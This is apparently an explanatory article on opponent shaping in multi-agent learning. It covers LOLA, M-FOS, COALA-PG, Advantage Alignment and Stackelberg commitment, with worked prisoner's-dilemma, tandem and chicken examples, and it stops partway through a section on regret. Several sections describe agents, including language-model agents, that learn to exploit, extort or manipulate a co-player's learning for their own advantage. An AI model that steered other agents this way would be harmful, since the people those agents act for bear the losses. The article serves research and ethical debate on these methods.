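# Is it manipulation to shape how another agent learns?

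## Learning agents in repeated games

A learning agent is a program that changes how it acts based on the results of its earlier actions. When two such agents play the same game repeatedly, each learns partly from the other's moves. An agent that can predict its partner's learning may therefore choose a move to influence that learning, accepting a worse result now to make its partner's later moves more favourable. Machine learning researchers call this opponent shaping, and it can look like either ordinary skilful play or manipulation.

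Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, paired two agents of this sort in a game where each must either cooperate or defect. One agent, which they call naive, adjusted its play after every batch of games to earn more in the next. During play, it used only the history of the current game. Its partner had the record of all the games so far, so it could observe how the naive agent's play changed from batch to batch. The partner had to infer from the moves what kind of opponent it faced. After training, the partner played to earn more over the whole series. Early on there was little defection, and the naive agent learned to cooperate. Towards the end, the partner exploited that cooperation.

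### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

Each round of that game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players choose at the same moment, and each then receives a reward, a number that it tries to make as large as it can over the whole game. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs in their analysis, with Row's reward first in each pair:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
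| **Row defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other player does. In a single round, defection is therefore always the best response, meaning the choice that earns a player the most given what the other does. It earns 2 rather than 1 if the other player cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other player defects. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium in a single round is mutual defection, which leaves both players with 0 when mutual cooperation would have given them 1 each.

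When a game is repeated, however, a player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. It therefore needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action based on what it has seen so far. Examples include "always defect" and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

Suppose that each round counts for a fraction γ of the one before it, either because the players care less about later rewards or because the game continues after each round only with probability γ. By the standard argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), rational players who know which round is the last will defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Without a known last round, tit-for-tat can deter defection. A player who defects once against it gains 1 point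 in that round but loses 2 in the next, when tit-for-tat defects and the player has gone back to cooperating. The later loss counts for 2γ, so a single defection lowers the player's total if γ is above one half. Two tit-for-tat players then have no reason to change, and their cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas run by Robert Axelrod, the first among programs he had invited game theorists to submit and the second with 63 entries. Its standing has fallen since. In a close replication two decades later it came fourteenth out of fifty, and it does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they start taking turns defecting. Over a long game with occasional errors, their average payoff falls to that of two players who choose at random, which is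 half a point a round with the payoffs above.

Always defecting also remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, since neither player gains by cooperating with someone who will never cooperate back. The folk theorem, a result in game theory, implies that for any share of the rounds, from none to all, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in exactly that share. Some equilibria favor one player. Suppose both players cooperate for two rounds, Row defects while Column cooperates in the third, and the pattern repeats. Row averages 4/3 a round and Column 1/3. If each would respond to any departure from the pattern by defecting forever, and both care enough about the future, neither gains by departing, since even Column would be giving up an average of 1/3 for 0.

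When a game has several stable outcomes, or equilibria, the problem of determining which one the players will reach is called equilibrium selection. Knowing that players choose best responses doesn't solve it, because every equilibrium consists of best responses. The outcome learning agents reach depends largely on where they start and how they learn, so an agent that can steer the learning stands to gain.

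### How naive learners reach mutual defection

An agent's update rule is the procedure by which it changes its policy after experience. A common kind treats the policy as a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, and nudges each of them in the direction that would raise the agent's reward. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, who introduced opponent shaping, write the rule for player 1 in this way:

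θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters, V₁ is the total reward player 1 can expect if both keep playing with those parameters, ∇V₁ is the change in θ₁ that raises V₁ fastest, and δ is the step size. Player 1 holds θ₂ fixed while computing its step, and player 2 follows the same rule with its own reward. An agent that learns this way is a naive learner, meaning that it improves its own reward while treating the other players as a fixed part of the environment.

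If θ₂ happens to encode tit-for-tat, a naive learner will avoid defecting, because V₁ already includes the retaliation that would follow. But the calculation leaves out that θ₂ will itself change, partly in response to what player 1 does.

Two agents that learn this way tend to push each other towards defection, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *a* after a round in which the learner cooperated, and with probability *b* after a round in which it defected. If the learner cooperates once more, it loses 1 point now but raises the chance that the partner cooperates next time by *a* − *b*, and it gains 2 points if the partner does. Cooperating therefore raises the learner's expected return only if 2γ(*a* − *b*) is greater than 1. Tit-for-tat meets this condition easily, because *a* − *b* is 1. But a partner that has not learned anything yet responds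 more or less at random. If *a* and *b* are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.96 as in Foerster and colleagues' work, the condition holds about one time in nine. Otherwise the learner's updates push it towards defecting whatever happened in the previous round. That makes the learner less responsive, which removes whatever reason its partner had to cooperate, so the partner's updates also push it towards defection. This happens even though each agent takes the best small step against the other's current behaviour.

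Foerster and colleagues ran such pairs 50 times. The naive learners finished with an average of −1.98 a round, or 0.02 on the table's scale, since each payoff in the study is 2 lower than in the table.

Language models can still learn to defect, even though they bring habits of cooperation from their earlier training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families on a prisoner's dilemma, which they disguised by labelling the actions A and B. Each model played against itself, with each player pursuing its own reward. Every model's payoff began above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down towards it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found the same with pairs of naive learners built on a small model, Gemma 2, which settled on mutual defection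 across five runs.

However, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners, a common type of learner, can escape mutual defection. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of each action's value after each possible outcome of the previous round, and mostly takes the action with the higher estimate. If the initial estimates are optimistic enough, two Q-learners can move from always defecting to a policy called Pavlov, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects after the rest. The proof covers self-play, where both players act from a single shared table of estimates and so always change in the same way.

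It also needs the right payoffs. Pavlov is stable only if γ exceeds the extra reward for defecting on a cooperator (2 − 1) divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (1 − 0). With the table above that ratio is 1, and γ is always below 1. A lone defection against Pavlov gains 1 point immediately, then leads to a round of mutual defection that loses 1 point, which counts for less because γ discounts it. Pavlov is therefore unstable in the prisoner's dilemma above, but it can be stable in others where mutual cooperation has a higher reward.

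### Learning in parameters and learning in context

Agents built on language models can also learn without any change to their parameters, by adapting their play to a record of earlier rounds in the context window, which holds the text the model can read at one time. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, describes this in-context learning as adaptation during use, from the history in the prompt, without parameter updates. Influence on what an agent learns this way lasts only as long as the context, unless someone saves what was learned, whereas changes to parameters carry over into the agent's next game against a different opponent.

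Another agent can steer learning that happens through parameter updates or in context. In the experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues, one language model learned to play in a way that influenced another's parameter updates between games. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied the same kind of influence on in-context learning. They trained an agent against many different fixed policies until it could work out what sort of partner it had and settle on a best response within a single game of 100 rounds. Then they froze its parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's adaptation to get it to cooperate on unequal terms. Within each game, the frozen agent's play changed only because the history it was reading had grown.

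That history can strongly affect how an agent plays. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. Seeing more rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, and in 20.6% when it could see eighty. When the researchers kept the prompt at the same length but replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation, much of the lost cooperation came back. A co-player has less power than the researchers had, because it can only add its own moves to the record, but in a two-player game those moves make up half of it.

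### Fair play or manipulation

Is it manipulation to choose moves for their effect on another agent's learning? The same question arises when an agent commits to a strategy in advance and leaves the other to find its best reply, because in both cases one player picks the outcome and relies on the other's self-interest to bring it about.

Those who call shaping another agent's learning fair play can argue that every good player anticipates the others' responses. Tit-for-tat is worth playing largely because of what it leads the other player to do, and hardly anyone would call that underhand. A learner's next update is another response, and a player who could foresee it but ignores it plays worse. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's article *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an intelligent agent should, intuitively, consider how its policy affects what its co-players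 learn. The article also reports that agents built on this principle frequently end up exploiting their co-players.

The opposing answer is that shaping a naive learner is manipulation, however the game turns out. The learner's update rule treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, so the learner can take the partner's moves into account but not the fact that the partner chose them in order to change it. On this view, feeding the learner experiences that will move its policy where one wants it exploits that blind spot and treats the learner as a mechanism to be driven. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn in their ethics statement of exploitation in which an agent "manipulates others' learning dynamics for unilateral advantage". Engineers may mean little more by the word than skilled handling, though, and philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative in the critical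 sense.

The question is about the conduct of the agent that steers, and the losses fall on whoever the steered agent acts for. That may well be a shopper, since Kang notes that AI agents are beginning to search and buy for consumers.

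## How one agent shapes another's updates

Shaping methods generally fall into two families, according to Weis and colleagues. In the first, the designer builds the co-player's update rule into the shaper's calculations, so the shaper can work out how a change in its play would alter the co-player's next update. In the second, the shaper repeatedly plays through many of the co-player's updates until it finds a way of playing that works well over the whole series. The second method can work with little more than a record of a great many of the co-player's moves, whereas the first requires detailed knowledge of the co-player.

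### LOLA and the imagined step

Foerster and colleagues called their original method Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner tries to raise this instead:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Δθ₂ is the step the co-player would take next if it were a naive learner, and η is the size of that step. V₂ is the co-player's expected return, and the subscript on each ∇ shows whose parameters vary. The LOLA learner therefore evaluates its policy against the co-player as it would be after that step.

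That update depends on θ₁, because the co-player learns from games against the shaper. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, single this out as the important point: LOLA treats Δθ₂ as a function of the shaper's own parameters and differentiates through it. For small steps, Foerster and colleagues arrive at this rule:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

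The term δ · ∇₁V₁ is the naive learner's entire update. The rest is the shaping term, which is the product of two quantities. ∇₂V₁ measures how the shaper's return would change if the co-player's parameters moved, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the co-player's direction of learning would change if the shaper's parameters moved. Their product pushes the shaper's parameters towards values that make the co-player's next update more beneficial to the shaper.

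In the earlier prisoner's dilemma calculation, one more cooperation changed the learner's return by 2γ(*a* − *b*) − 1, where *a* and *b* are the partner's chances of cooperating after the learner cooperates and after it defects. When the partner is the shaper and the learner does not reciprocate, the shaper loses 1 point each time it cooperates, so the ordinary term pushes *a* down. But with γ at 0.96, raising *a* by 0.1 adds about 0.19 to what the learner gains by cooperating, and the shaper receives 2 points whenever the learner cooperates. The shaping term includes this effect, so it pushes *a* up and, for the same reason, *b* down. A high *a* and a low *b* amount to tit-for-tat, which pairs of LOLA learners played about 81% of the time in Foerster and colleagues' runs, compared with 21% for naive pairs.

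Predicting the co-player's step does not have this effect on its own. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, compared LOLA with an older method that they call LookAhead. A LookAhead learner predicts the same step but treats it as fixed while working out its own best change. Pairs of LookAhead learners mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The argument that every good player anticipates the others therefore applies to LookAhead, but it covers LOLA only if anticipating also includes choosing moves in order to change what the other player learns.

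In its exact form, LOLA needs the co-player's parameters, rewards and update rule, including a guess at the step size. If the shaper can't compute exact derivatives, it can estimate them from recorded games, but the records must include the co-player's rewards. If the co-player's parameters are hidden, the shaper can estimate them by finding the values that make the co-player's observed moves most likely.

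Foerster and colleagues tried this in the Coin Game, where two agents, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Pairs of LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. Pairs that used fitted models of each other did so about 60% of the time. A fitted model can't recover a neural network's true parameters, because many different settings produce the same behaviour. The resulting errors make the shaping less reliable.

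### Two shapers on a tandem

LOLA assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, which is false if the co-player is using LOLA too. Letcher and colleagues devised a small game to show the consequences. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing in opposite directions, and push their pedals with forces *x* and *y*, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. They move together only if their forces roughly cancel, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Each rider tries to make its own loss as small as possible:

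L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Let the combined force be *s* = x + y. Each naive rider follows the slope of their own loss. Rider 1's loss changes at a rate of 2s − 2 as *x* increases, and rider 2's changes at the same rate as *y* increases, so both stop adjusting when s = 1. The total loss, 2s² − 2s, is then 0.

Suppose instead that each rider accounts for how their own force affects the other's next step, with a step size of 0.1. Rider 1 expects rider 2 to change *y* by −0.1 × (2s − 2), which would bring the combined force to 0.8s + 0.2. Rider 1 therefore expects each added unit of force to raise the total by only 0.8, because rider 2 would reduce their own force by 0.2. Rider 1's loss after the imagined step is (0.8s + 0.2)² − 2x, which changes with *x* at a rate of 1.6(0.8s + 0.2) − 2. At s = 1, where the naive riders stopped, this rate is −0.4, so rider 1 expects to benefit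 from pushing harder until 0.8s + 0.2 reaches 1.25, at s = 1.3125. Rider 2 makes the same calculation. The total loss is now 2 × 1.3125² − 2 × 1.3125, or about 0.82.

At that point each rider predicts that the other is about to ease off and bring the combined force down to 1.25. Neither does, because neither is a naive learner, and both end up worse off on average than if they had never looked ahead. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". With LOLA's small-step approximation, which they used in their experiments, the riders settle at 1.33 with a total loss of 0.89. LookAhead riders make the same prediction without trying to steer each other, and they settle at 1 with a total loss of 0, so the damage comes from the steering.

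LOLA's assumption is true against a naive rider. With the same step sizes, the combined force settles near 1.12. That is too high for the naive rider, which lowers its force by about 0.024 at every update, and too low for the LOLA rider, which raises its own by the same amount. With each update, the LOLA rider's loss falls by about 0.05 and the naive rider's loss rises by as much. These changes continue forever because the game sets no limit on the forces. At every update, the naive rider takes a small step that is sensible given the force it currently faces.

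Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1. SOS lowers this number when shaping would push the update against LookAhead's direction, and near points where naive learners would stop changing. Two SOS agents bring the average loss in the tandem game back to 0, and they still mostly play tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

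However, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) found that in the tandem game, a LOLA learner can exploit an SOS learner, which restrains itself in this way. If two people each choose one of these algorithms for their agent, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because LOLA is the better choice whatever the other person picks, but both would do better if both picked SOS than if both picked LOLA.

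Another possible remedy is to correct the learner's false assumption about its co-player. A second-order LOLA learner assumes that its co-player uses LOLA, a third-order learner assumes a second-order co-player, and so on. These calculations may never converge. With a step size of 1 in the tandem game, the calculated steps roughly double with each order. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) instead trained neural networks to find a pair of update rules that each predict the other correctly. Solving their equations for the tandem game with a step size of 0.1 gives one such pair, which settles at a combined force of about 1.17 and a total loss of 0.40. Accurate predictions halve the loss in this case but don't remove it. Willi and colleagues also proved that shapers with consistent predictions do not always stay at the resting points of naive learners, contrary to the earlier suspicion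 that LOLA's arrogance came from its mistaken picture of the co-player.

### A game made of games

Looking one step ahead covers little of a co-player's learning when that learning will continue for hundreds of steps. Imagining more steps takes more computation, and it can also change what the shaper learns. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they imagine only a few steps. If they imagine many, each learns extortion, a policy that makes cooperation the other player's best reply while giving the extorter most of the gain. Two extorters then do badly against each other. The researchers attribute this to how the imagined learner changes. It starts from the co-player's real parameters, so after a few steps it still resembles the real co-player, which is also a shaper and does not give in easily. After many steps it has become a naive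 learner that gives in easily and no longer resembles the real co-player.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, avoided imagined steps altogether. Their method, M-FOS, sets up a larger game, the meta-game, in which a single move is a whole episode of the original game. The state of the meta-game consists of the policies that both players used in the last episode. The shaper's move is to choose its policy for the next one, and its reward is its return from that episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, training works like this:

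1. Both players start with random policies.
2. They play an episode with those policies.
3. The co-player updates its policy by its own rule.
4. A neural network, the meta-policy, chooses the shaper's next policy.
5. After 100 rounds of steps 2 to 4, the training algorithm adjusts the meta-policy to raise the shaper's total reward over all 100 episodes, and the process begins again with a fresh co-player.

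M-FOS learns by trial and error, without differentiating the co-player's update. If a sacrifice in the fifth episode changes the co-player in a way that brings higher rewards from the tenth onwards, the total reward will include that gain, so a general-purpose learning algorithm can discover it. Against a naive learner, M-FOS found a plan that no one-step method could have calculated. It plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperative enough, then alternates between defecting and something close to extortion, so that the learner keeps swinging between policies.

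In the prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues let the shaper see the co-player's parameters, which are just five probabilities of cooperating. In the Coin Game, it saw only how the last episode had gone. In both games, the shaper had no access to the co-player's update rule and didn't need to know the co-player's rewards. It learned instead by practicing against a co-player that the training process repeatedly restarted, so whoever trains the shaper needs a supply of co-players that learn in much the same way as the one it will eventually meet.

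M-FOS also avoids LOLA's regress, because when two M-FOS agents play each other, neither has to model the other's update. But training two of them together could still end in any of several equilibria. To select one, Lu and colleagues first train the shaper only against naive learners, then gradually replace these with other M-FOS agents. The selection therefore starts from strategies that work against a learner that can be steered.

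For more complex games, M-FOS uses one network to play within an episode and another to adjust the play between episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Shaper, an algorithm that merges the two into a single network with a memory. The network keeps its memory between episodes and clears it only after the whole series, by which time the co-player has updated many times.

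Khan and colleagues divide this memory into history and context. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which an agent needs to play strategies like tit-for-tat. Context is the record of earlier episodes, which contains traces of how the co-player's policy has been changing. In their example of rock-paper-scissors, a shaper that couldn't adapt between episodes could do no better than choose the three moves equally often, because the co-player would learn the best reply to any bias in its play. A shaper that can adapt can exploit each best reply as the co-player learns it. Khan and colleagues define shaping as "acting to manipulate the coplayer's learning dynamics", but they use "manipulate" as a technical description and do not discuss whether such conduct is wrong.

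When the co-player learns in context, shaping doesn't even require a meta-game. The co-player's learning all happens within one episode, so an agent that maximises its return over the episode already benefits from steering that learning. Weis and colleagues used two reinforcement learning methods, one of them a standard algorithm that treats the other players as part of the environment. Neither method included assumptions about how co-players learn, but shaping still emerged, so an agent can learn to shape others without anyone intending it to.

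### Keeping account of a batch of games

Learners usually play a batch of games in parallel with the same policy and then make one update from all the results, which makes it harder for a shaper to tell what effect its own moves had. Suppose that a batch contains 100 games. By defecting in one of them, the shaper gains 1 point now but shifts the learner's update so that the shaper earns 0.02 points less in each of the next 100 games. A shaper that follows only one game at a time sees a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.02, so it learns to defect. But the losses across all 100 games add up to 2 points, so defecting leaves the shaper 1 point worse off overall.

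Meulemans and colleagues built the correct accounting into their algorithm, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). Policy gradient methods make an action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. COALA-PG gives an action in one game of a batch of B games this much credit:

(1/B) × [the shaper's remaining rewards in the current episode of that game] + (1/B) × [its rewards in all later episodes, added up over all B games]

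Until the learner updates, a shaper's action can affect only the game in which the shaper took it. After the update, the action affects every game in the batch, because the learner plays them all with its changed policy. COALA-PG adds up the resulting adjustments across the batch, where an ordinary method would average them. A single action has only about 1/B of the influence on the learner's update, where B is the number of games in the batch, so averaging would make the shaping signal vanish as batches grew.

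Khan and colleagues had approached the same problem by blending the Shaper network's memories of the parallel games at every step. Meulemans and colleagues say that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode. When they used the M-FOS rule to train agents with long memories, the agents defected from the start and never shaped any other agent.

COALA-PG does not use the co-player's parameters, rewards or update rule. It does require knowing when the co-player updates and which games feed into each update, because the two parts of the credit formula divide at the update. Like M-FOS, it also requires observing learners go through the learning process many times.

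### Rewarding the co-player for a good past

Calculation has also become simpler since LOLA. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) uses the co-player's action values, which are its estimates of the return from each action, instead of its parameters. It assumes that the co-player chooses each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to the action's value. If cooperating and defecting have equal values, the co-player cooperates half the time. If the shaper starts to retaliate and the value of defecting falls by 1, the co-player cooperates about 73% of the time.

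A LOQA agent uses sampled games to estimate how its moves affect the co-player's return, and hence the co-player's choices. It doesn't have to simulate any updates, so training is faster. Training on the Coin Game takes about two hours on one processor, compared with eight for the method of Zhao and colleagues. The agent needs to know the co-player's rewards, and needs either the co-player's action values or its own estimate of them.

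Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this to a formula with no second derivatives. It uses advantages. The advantage of a move is the difference between the return a player can expect after it and the return the player could expect on average from the same situation. An ordinary policy gradient learner makes a move more likely if its own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the shaper's own advantage with this:

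A* = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), over all k < t] · A₂(t)

A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the advantages to the shaper and to the co-player at time *t*, and β sets the weight of the shaping term. The sum in brackets adds up the shaper's own past advantages, counting recent ones more heavily. In plain words, the rule is to reward the other player when the shared past has been good for me, and to punish it when the past has been bad. The shaping term therefore works in four ways:

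| | Move is good for the co-player | Move is bad for the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Past was good for the shaper** | Makes the move more likely | Makes the move less likely |
| **Past was bad for the shaper** | Makes the move less likely | Makes the move more likely |

Suppose that cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the shaper and +1 for the co-player, and set βγ to 1 for simplicity. If the shaper's past advantages add up to +1, A* is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the shaper becomes more likely to cooperate even though its own advantage from cooperating is negative. If its past advantages add up to −1, A* is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, and it becomes less likely to cooperate than an ordinary learner would be.

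This steers the co-player because the co-player's earlier moves affected how well the shaper did. If kind treatment tends to follow moves that helped the shaper, those moves become more valuable to the co-player, and it learns to make them more often. The argument assumes that the co-player is learning to maximise its own return and that it favours actions with higher values in the way LOQA supposes.

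Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's shaping term has the same form as Advantage Alignment's, apart from a scaling factor. LOLA's can also be written as a product of the two players' advantages, under a simplifying assumption about how the co-player's parameters affect its policy. They also proved that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium, every move a player actually makes has an advantage of zero, so the shaping term vanishes. LOLA players in the tandem game, by contrast, push each other away from the fixed point.

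With more than two players, the *Advantage Alignment* formula can lead the shaper to punish a player who did nothing to harm it along with the one who did. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that multiplies the sum of the shaper's past advantages by each other player's present advantage, then adds up the results. The sum of past advantages is the same for every other player, so it doesn't distinguish those who harmed the shaper from those who didn't.

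The co-player's advantages depend on its rewards, so the shaper has to know or estimate those rewards. Duque and colleagues tested the method in a negotiation game in which two agents divide items that they value differently. Each agent's values are private in the original game, but the researchers made them public so that the shaper wouldn't have what they call "an unfair edge" over ordinary learners by using information those learners lacked.

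### What each method must know

The methods differ greatly in how much they need to know about the co-player:

| Method | Co-player's parameters | Co-player's rewards | How the co-player learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Yes, or a model fitted to its moves | Yes | Assumes a naive step of a given size |
| LOQA | No, but its action values or an estimate of them | Yes | Assumes it favours actions with higher values |
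| Advantage Alignment | No | Yes, or an estimate | Assumes it maximises its return and favours actions with higher values |
| M-FOS | Yes in the prisoner's dilemma, no in the Coin Game | No | Finds out by practice |
| Shaper | No | No | Finds out by practice |
| COALA-PG | No | No | Finds out by practice, but uses the timing and batches of updates |

Keeping an agent's parameters and rewards secret would hinder LOLA, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, but would do little to stop a shaper that had practised on similar learners. Such a shaper only needs to see the agent's moves, which the agent cannot hide from a co-player.

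### What the shaper changes

In all of these methods, the shaper controls only its own play. LOLA may read the co-player's parameters to calculate the changed parameters θ₂ + Δθ₂, but it never writes them into the co-player. Only the co-player's own update rule changes its parameters, and it does so to raise the co-player's own return. The shaper affects that change through the experience the co-player learns from, which includes which of its moves are met with cooperation or defection and what it earns as a result.

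Shaping doesn't change the co-player's reward function, and so doesn't change its goals. It also leaves the co-player's code, including its update rule, unchanged. The shaper doesn't need to make any false statements. In a prisoner's dilemma without messages, it cannot state anything, and the co-player records the rewards it really received. If the co-player learns that cooperating earned it more reward in those games, it has learned something true. But it can't tell from those games whether the shaper will keep playing the same way once the co-player has learned to cooperate.

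## Leading by commitment

A player can settle that doubt by binding itself to one strategy, which game theorists call a commitment. The player who commits is the leader, and the player who responds is the follower. The leader needs to know how the follower would best respond to each strategy, so that it can commit to the strategy whose best response benefits the leader most. It doesn't need to calculate the follower's next update, as a LOLA learner does.

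Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, write the leader's problem like this:

maximise A(x, y), where y is a best response to x

Here *x* is the leader's strategy, which may be a set of probabilities for several actions, *y* is the follower's response, and A is the leader's expected payoff. A solution is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the leader's payoff there is its Stackelberg value. This is the most the leader can earn by committing to one fixed strategy, possibly a random one, when the follower responds as well as it can. Under this definition, a follower with several equally good responses picks the one the leader prefers.

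*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives a small game, much like a bargain, that shows why a leader might randomise. In each round, the two players can do a job together that brings in 1 point, and the leader decides who gets it. The follower can instead take a job elsewhere that brings it, say, 0.2 points and leaves the leader with nothing. If the leader always kept the point, the follower would go elsewhere. If the leader commits to keeping it in a random 80% of rounds, the follower expects 0.2 from working together, the same as elsewhere, and stays. The leader then expects 0.8, which is its Stackelberg value.

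A leader that knows the follower's payoffs never does worse by committing than it would in a Nash equilibrium of the same game. It could always commit to its strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower's strategy would still be a best response.

### From von Stackelberg to Bully and Godfather

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this kind of leadership in 1934, in a book on markets with few sellers. Suppose that two firms have no production costs, and that the price of their product is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If they choose their output at the same time, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If one firm can commit first, it earns the most by selling 6 units. The other's best response is to sell 3, so the price is 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would earn more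 by cutting its own output to 4.5. But a follower who expected that cut would produce more than 3, so the leader gains only if it can't reduce its output later.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling made this inability to back down central to his account of bargaining. He used "strategic move" for any act that influences another person's choice by changing what that person expects one to do. In one of his examples, two parachutists land apart and need to meet. If one announces by radio where he is, and adds that his receiver is broken and he will stay put, the other has to do all the walking. Schelling also analysed threats and promises, which commit a player to a particular response instead of a particular action. A threat commits the player to a response it would rather not carry out when the time comes.

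Michael Littman and Peter Stone applied these ideas to learning agents in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001). Their followers were Q-learners, and they proposed two strategies for leading them:

- **Bully** relies on stubbornness. It always plays the single action that will earn it the most once the follower has learned its best response.
- **Godfather** relies on a threat. It picks a pair of actions that would give both players more than they could guarantee themselves alone, and plays its half. If the follower doesn't play the other half, Godfather punishes it in the next round.

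In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to any fixed action is to defect, so Bully defects too and both players get 0. Godfather plays tit-for-tat, so a patient follower that remembers the previous round cooperates, and both players get 1.

### The same act in three games

Bully does the same thing in every game, but the effect on the follower varies widely. Three standard games show this.

In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If both go to the leader's favourite, the leader gets 2 and the follower 1. If both go to the follower's favourite, the leader gets 1 and the follower 2. If they go to different events, both get 0. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 if both swerve, and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch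 a stag together, which is worth 4 to each. Either can instead catch a hare alone, which is worth 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0.

Without a leader, the players may end up in a mixed equilibrium, where each chooses at random with probabilities that give the other no reason to change. In the battle of the sexes, each goes to their own favourite two thirds of the time. They meet on only four evenings in nine, and each averages 2/3. In chicken, each driver swerves half the time and averages 2. In the stag hunt, each hunter averages 3, the same as when both hunt hares.

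| Game | Leader commits to | Leader gets | Follower gets | Each gets in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | Its favourite event | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Chicken | Going straight | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | Hunting the stag | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The leader is equally selfish and stubborn in all three games. The leader's commitment hurts the follower in chicken, helps the follower a little in the battle of the sexes, and helps both players equally in the stag hunt. If steering is wrong only when it harms the one steered, then committing can be wrong in chicken and harmless in the stag hunt, even though the leader reasons the same way in both.

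The verdict also depends on the baseline we compare the follower's result with. In the battle of the sexes, the follower gets 1 point, which is more than 2/3 but less than the 2 points it would have got as the leader.

A threat can leave the follower better off than stubbornness would. In chicken, a Godfather can offer mutual swerving and go straight for one round whenever the follower has just gone straight. A sufficiently patient follower then gets 3 points a round, compared with 1 against Bully. But threats can also be unfair, as in extortion.

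If both players try to lead, the result can be worse than if neither did. Two Bullies playing chicken both go straight and get 0 in every round. Similarly, two LOLA agents in the tandem game both lose by steering.

### Teaching a follower by repetition

Commitment works only if the follower can see it or learn of it. If a driver secretly resolves to go straight and the opponent still swerves half the time, they crash half the time. The committed driver averages 2, the same as in the mixed equilibrium, and the opponent's average falls to 0.5.

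In a repeated game, the leader doesn't have to announce anything, because the follower can learn the strategy from experience. The standard argument uses the idea of regret. A learner's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout:

regret after T rounds = (total reward of the best single action) − (total reward earned)

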